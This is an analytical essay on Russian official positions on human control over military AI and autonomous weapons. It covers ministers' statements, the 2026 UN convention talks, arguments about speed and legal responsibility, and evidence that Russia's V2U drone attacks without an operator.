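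The familiar quotation leaves out part of what he said. *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (Nadibaidze, 2022), a study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute in Philadelphia, cites RIA Novosti's report of the same day for the rest. Davydov wanted robots to spare people from dying in combat, and he added that humans would always have to set the machines' tasks and control their actions. So he expected people to stop fighting but to keep command of the machines.

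It is less clear how much command Davydov had in mind. An officer who orders a robot to destroy any vehicle on a certain road has set its task, though he may never see the vehicles. Controlling the robot's actions requires more, probably at least that someone watches it and can intervene. Davydov's condition would rule out an unsupervised machine, but it does not clearly require a person to approve each shot.

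### What other officials have said

Alexander Osadchuk, who headed the Defence Ministry's Main Directorate for Innovative Development, made the plainest promise. On 18 August 2023 the television channel Zvezda asked him what would remain an exclusively human responsibility in the army. He replied that artificial intelligence would never have the right to use weapons, TASS reported, and added, "We will never be able to trust this to artificial intelligence." He approved of using AI to identify objects and advise on decisions. But an operator who sees a blurred shape labelled "tank" has little basis for disagreeing with the software, so the operator could exercise little independent judgement even if the ministry kept Osadchuk's promise.

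His answer matched the official position. According to Bendett, the ministry had released its only public document on military AI in March 2023, which required human control over many, though not all, aspects of its use.

Other officials had sounded much keener on independent machines. In February 2016 Pavel Popov, a deputy defence minister, promised combat robots "able to act independently on the battlefield", according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Army to Introduce New 'Robot Warriors'* (2016). Nadibaidze records that in 2021 Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, announced that Russia had begun producing robots that could fight autonomously. Neither man is on record saying that the robots would choose whom to kill, and a robot that only drives itself also acts independently. Shoigu was probably exaggerating, since Chatham House found only experimental prototypes of such machines that year.

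Engineers and managers have been more precise about the decision to fire. Mikhail Medvedev, who directs a robotics institute at Russia's Southern Federal University, predicted that military drones would "make all decisions except firing the weapon", as quoted in C4ISRNET's *Russian roboticist sees all-but-lethal autonomous weapon systems by 2030*. Sergei Abramov, an industrial director at the state arms corporation Rostec, said in February 2019 that many weapons Rostec was developing could select targets themselves. But he thought anyone who switches such a weapon to fully autonomous mode must be "100% certain that the target is right".

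Abramov's condition is strict for a missile aimed at a known bunker. It makes much less sense for a drone that searches for its own targets, because nobody can be certain about a target the drone has not found yet.

*Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues, 2021), a CNA study of Russian-language sources, found that most Russian military writers, like Osadchuk, wanted an operator to stay in the decision cycle, for both military and ethical reasons. But some predicted that future war would inevitably involve total autonomy.

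### Russia at the United Nations

Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Up to early 2022, according to Nadibaidze, Russia opposed a ban and any other new regulation. Its diplomats nevertheless said they did not doubt the need for human control over the machine. They also argued that autonomous weapons could avoid some of the mistakes human operators make, if developers gave the weapons adequate data.

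The diplomats described these weapons as a technology of the future while at home Shoigu was announcing their production. Nadibaidze takes the contradiction as a sign that the Russian establishment was still debating the question. Another, simpler explanation is that a diplomat resisting regulation benefits from calling the weapons hypothetical, while a minister benefits from boasting about them.

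The Defence Ministry's working definition of an autonomous weapons system covers unmanned equipment "that is not a munition". A drone that explodes on its target is arguably a munition, so this definition could exclude the weapons that have come closest to full autonomy in Ukraine.

Russia's latest position dates from the convention's review conference of 16–21 November 2026. More than 100 states wanted a new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Russia held up the opening day with a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

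Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By two o'clock on the last morning, the draft read only "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been deleted. States ended up with a mandate to produce an instrument whose legal status is unsettled. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

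Løvold plainly favours a treaty, and his details depend on what delegates told him because much of the bargaining took place in private. The Guardian's account agrees with his on the main point, that Russian objections blocked the mandate to negotiate. Løvold also blames the United States for weakening the text.

A government can refuse a treaty and still require human approval in its own army. But without a treaty, Osadchuk's promise is only a policy, which the ministry can change without telling anyone. Russian law is unlikely to make the promise binding, because the draft AI law that Russia put forward in March 2026 explicitly exempts defence and security, according to CSIS.

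### The argument from speed

Davydov's first reason for preferring robots was that they act faster. People who expect human approval to disappear build on that claim:

1. Machines can find and attack targets faster than humans can.
2. In combat, the slower side loses.
3. Armies will therefore stop waiting for a human to approve each attack.

Davydov asserted only the first step, and his insistence on human control suggests that he rejected the last. Edmonds and colleagues report that Russians who predicted total autonomy did so partly because of how they interpreted American intentions. They reasoned that if the United States is going to remove the human, Russia must do the same. Bendett is more cautious and warns that as decisions speed up, an operator may still make the final decision but find it hard to decide correctly.

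The first step is true of computation, but human approval is often a small part of the time an attack takes. According to a presentation on battlefield robotization from the Russian site csr-nw.ru (2026), networks and robots cut artillery's reaction time from several hours to seconds. Even if that is right, most of the time saved comes from linking the sensor to the gun, and an army could do that and still have a person approve each strike.

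If a drone takes five minutes to fly to its target after a ten-second approval, removing the approval shortens the attack by about 3 per cent. If a defensive gun has 20 seconds to stop an incoming missile, the same approval takes up half the available time. The second step of the argument is therefore strong for missile defence and weak for most attacks on trucks and trenches.

The argument becomes stronger as the number of machines grows. If an operator supervises 20 drones and each reports a possible target every five minutes, he receives 240 requests an hour and has 15 seconds for each. With 100 drones he has three seconds. At that point he will be pressing the button without really looking, so the army does not need to abolish approval. Approval of this kind seems more likely than an order that formally removes the operator.

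Even if both premises hold, the conclusion also requires that the speed gained be worth more than the human's contribution. Nadibaidze argues that none of this is inevitable, because policymakers decide how to use a technology. She is right, but a government that believes its enemy has already removed the human from the decision will expect to be at a disadvantage if it doesn't do the same.

### Reasons to keep a human

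One reason is that machines can make errors. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of a missile attack was a false alarm. An automatic response could have started a nuclear war. Nadibaidze thinks the memory of Petrov helps explain why Russians do not fully trust machines with important decisions.

The Petrov case is a powerful argument for human control of nuclear weapons, because a single mistake could start a nuclear war. It is weaker for small attack drones, because a mistake may kill several people without any risk of escalation, and an army at war may accept that. An operator can still catch many of the false alarms that recognition software produces, but only if he has time to check them. Russia's diplomats are right that tired people make mistakes too, but their condition of adequate data is hard to meet when the enemy keeps changing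 his camouflage.

Legal responsibility is another reason. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, and forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. These duties fall on people. If an operator approves a strike on a bus that he knows is full of civilians, a prosecutor knows whom to charge. If a drone picks out the bus by itself an hour after launch, the soldier who launched it can say he didn't choose the bus, and the programmer can say he didn't know about it.

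Defenders of autonomous weapons answer that the commander who orders the launch remains responsible, just as he does when he fires a shell at a place he cannot see. That is fair when he can foresee roughly what the weapon will hit, but much less convincing when a drone roams over inhabited country. The legal argument is a good reason for an army to keep a human in the loop, but it is little reason to expect this of an army whose officers do not fear prosecution.

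Commanders also have their own reasons for wanting control. Bendett reports that Defence Ministry officials say the final decision always belongs to the human commander. Some in the ministry argue that a neural network learns only from official manuals and expert knowledge, so it would miss the inventive and risky solutions that a commander finds through a lifetime of experience.

That is a decent argument against letting software plan a battle, but a drone doesn't need to be inventive to attack a truck. A commander's fear that the drone will attack one of his own trucks is probably a better safeguard, though that fear would weaken as target recognition improved. RAND's *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition* suggests that Russian leaders might endorse fully autonomous systems if they become technologically feasible.

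### The V2U drone

In Ukraine, jamming has been a bigger reason to remove the operator than the need for speed. For example, the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone made of foam and plywood, uses lock-on so that it can finish an attack on the operator's chosen target after jamming cuts the link. CSIS cites reports of about 2,200 launches of one version, the Molniya-2, in September 2025, against roughly 400 of the more expensive Lancet. Lancets also normally attack targets that a person has chosen. So in the drones Russia was using in large numbers, AI mostly finished attacks that humans had started.

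Official announcements do not show that this has changed. In December 2025 the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, said deliveries of drones with automatic target acquisition had begun and would increase exponentially in 2026, according to TASS's *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention* (2025). "Acquisition" may well mean only locking on to a target an operator has picked.

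The V2U is different. This attack drone carries up to 3 kilograms of explosives over an estimated 40 to 60 kilometres. CSIS bases its judgement that the V2U has probably fought fully autonomously on three kinds of evidence:

- **Communications.** V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile phone network, which could connect them to an operator. Those from October and November had no modem or any other external link.
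- **Computing.** The drone carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer designed for AI, and reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely used neural network for detecting objects in images.
- **Behaviour.** In May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked.

The missing modem is the best of this evidence, because specialists can confirm its absence by examining a captured drone. Without a link, nobody can approve a target or call off an attack after launch. But the lack of a link does not prove that the drone chooses its own target. Many cruise missiles also fly without an operator, to coordinates that a person selected beforehand. The computer and object-detection software could let the drone choose a target itself, and a drone that only flew to fixed coordinates would hardly need to detect vehicles.

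The attack in May 2025 may not close this gap, because it took place before Ukraine recovered any of the modem-free drones that CSIS describes, and even the V2Us from June and July still had modems. An operator may therefore have been able to direct the seven drones, or at least stop them. CSIS also only infers that V2Us coordinate by recognising markings painted on each other's wings. Much of the technical evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in publicising Russian abuses, though its soldiers need accurate information about the drones that attack them. Given these limits in the evidence, CSIS's "likely" seems about right.

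If CSIS is correct, Osadchuk's promise of "never" held for little more than two years. The ministry could reply that a human still decides to use the weapon when he launches it, but few people who heard the promise would have understood it that way. No evidence connects Grigoriev or his foundation to the V2U.

Ukraine may have taken the same step earlier. Small Wars Journal (2026) discussed a report in August that ten Ukrainian drones had cut their communications link around the middle of 2024, searched for targets with onboard AI and struck without human input in the final decision. The journal suggested that, if confirmed, this would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat. That is debatable, because a UN report suggested in March 2021 that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had attacked autonomously in Libya, although it remains unclear whether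 it did. Neither the Ukrainian test nor the V2U attack of May 2025 has a public record, such as flight logs or the drones' software, that would show who or what chose the targets.
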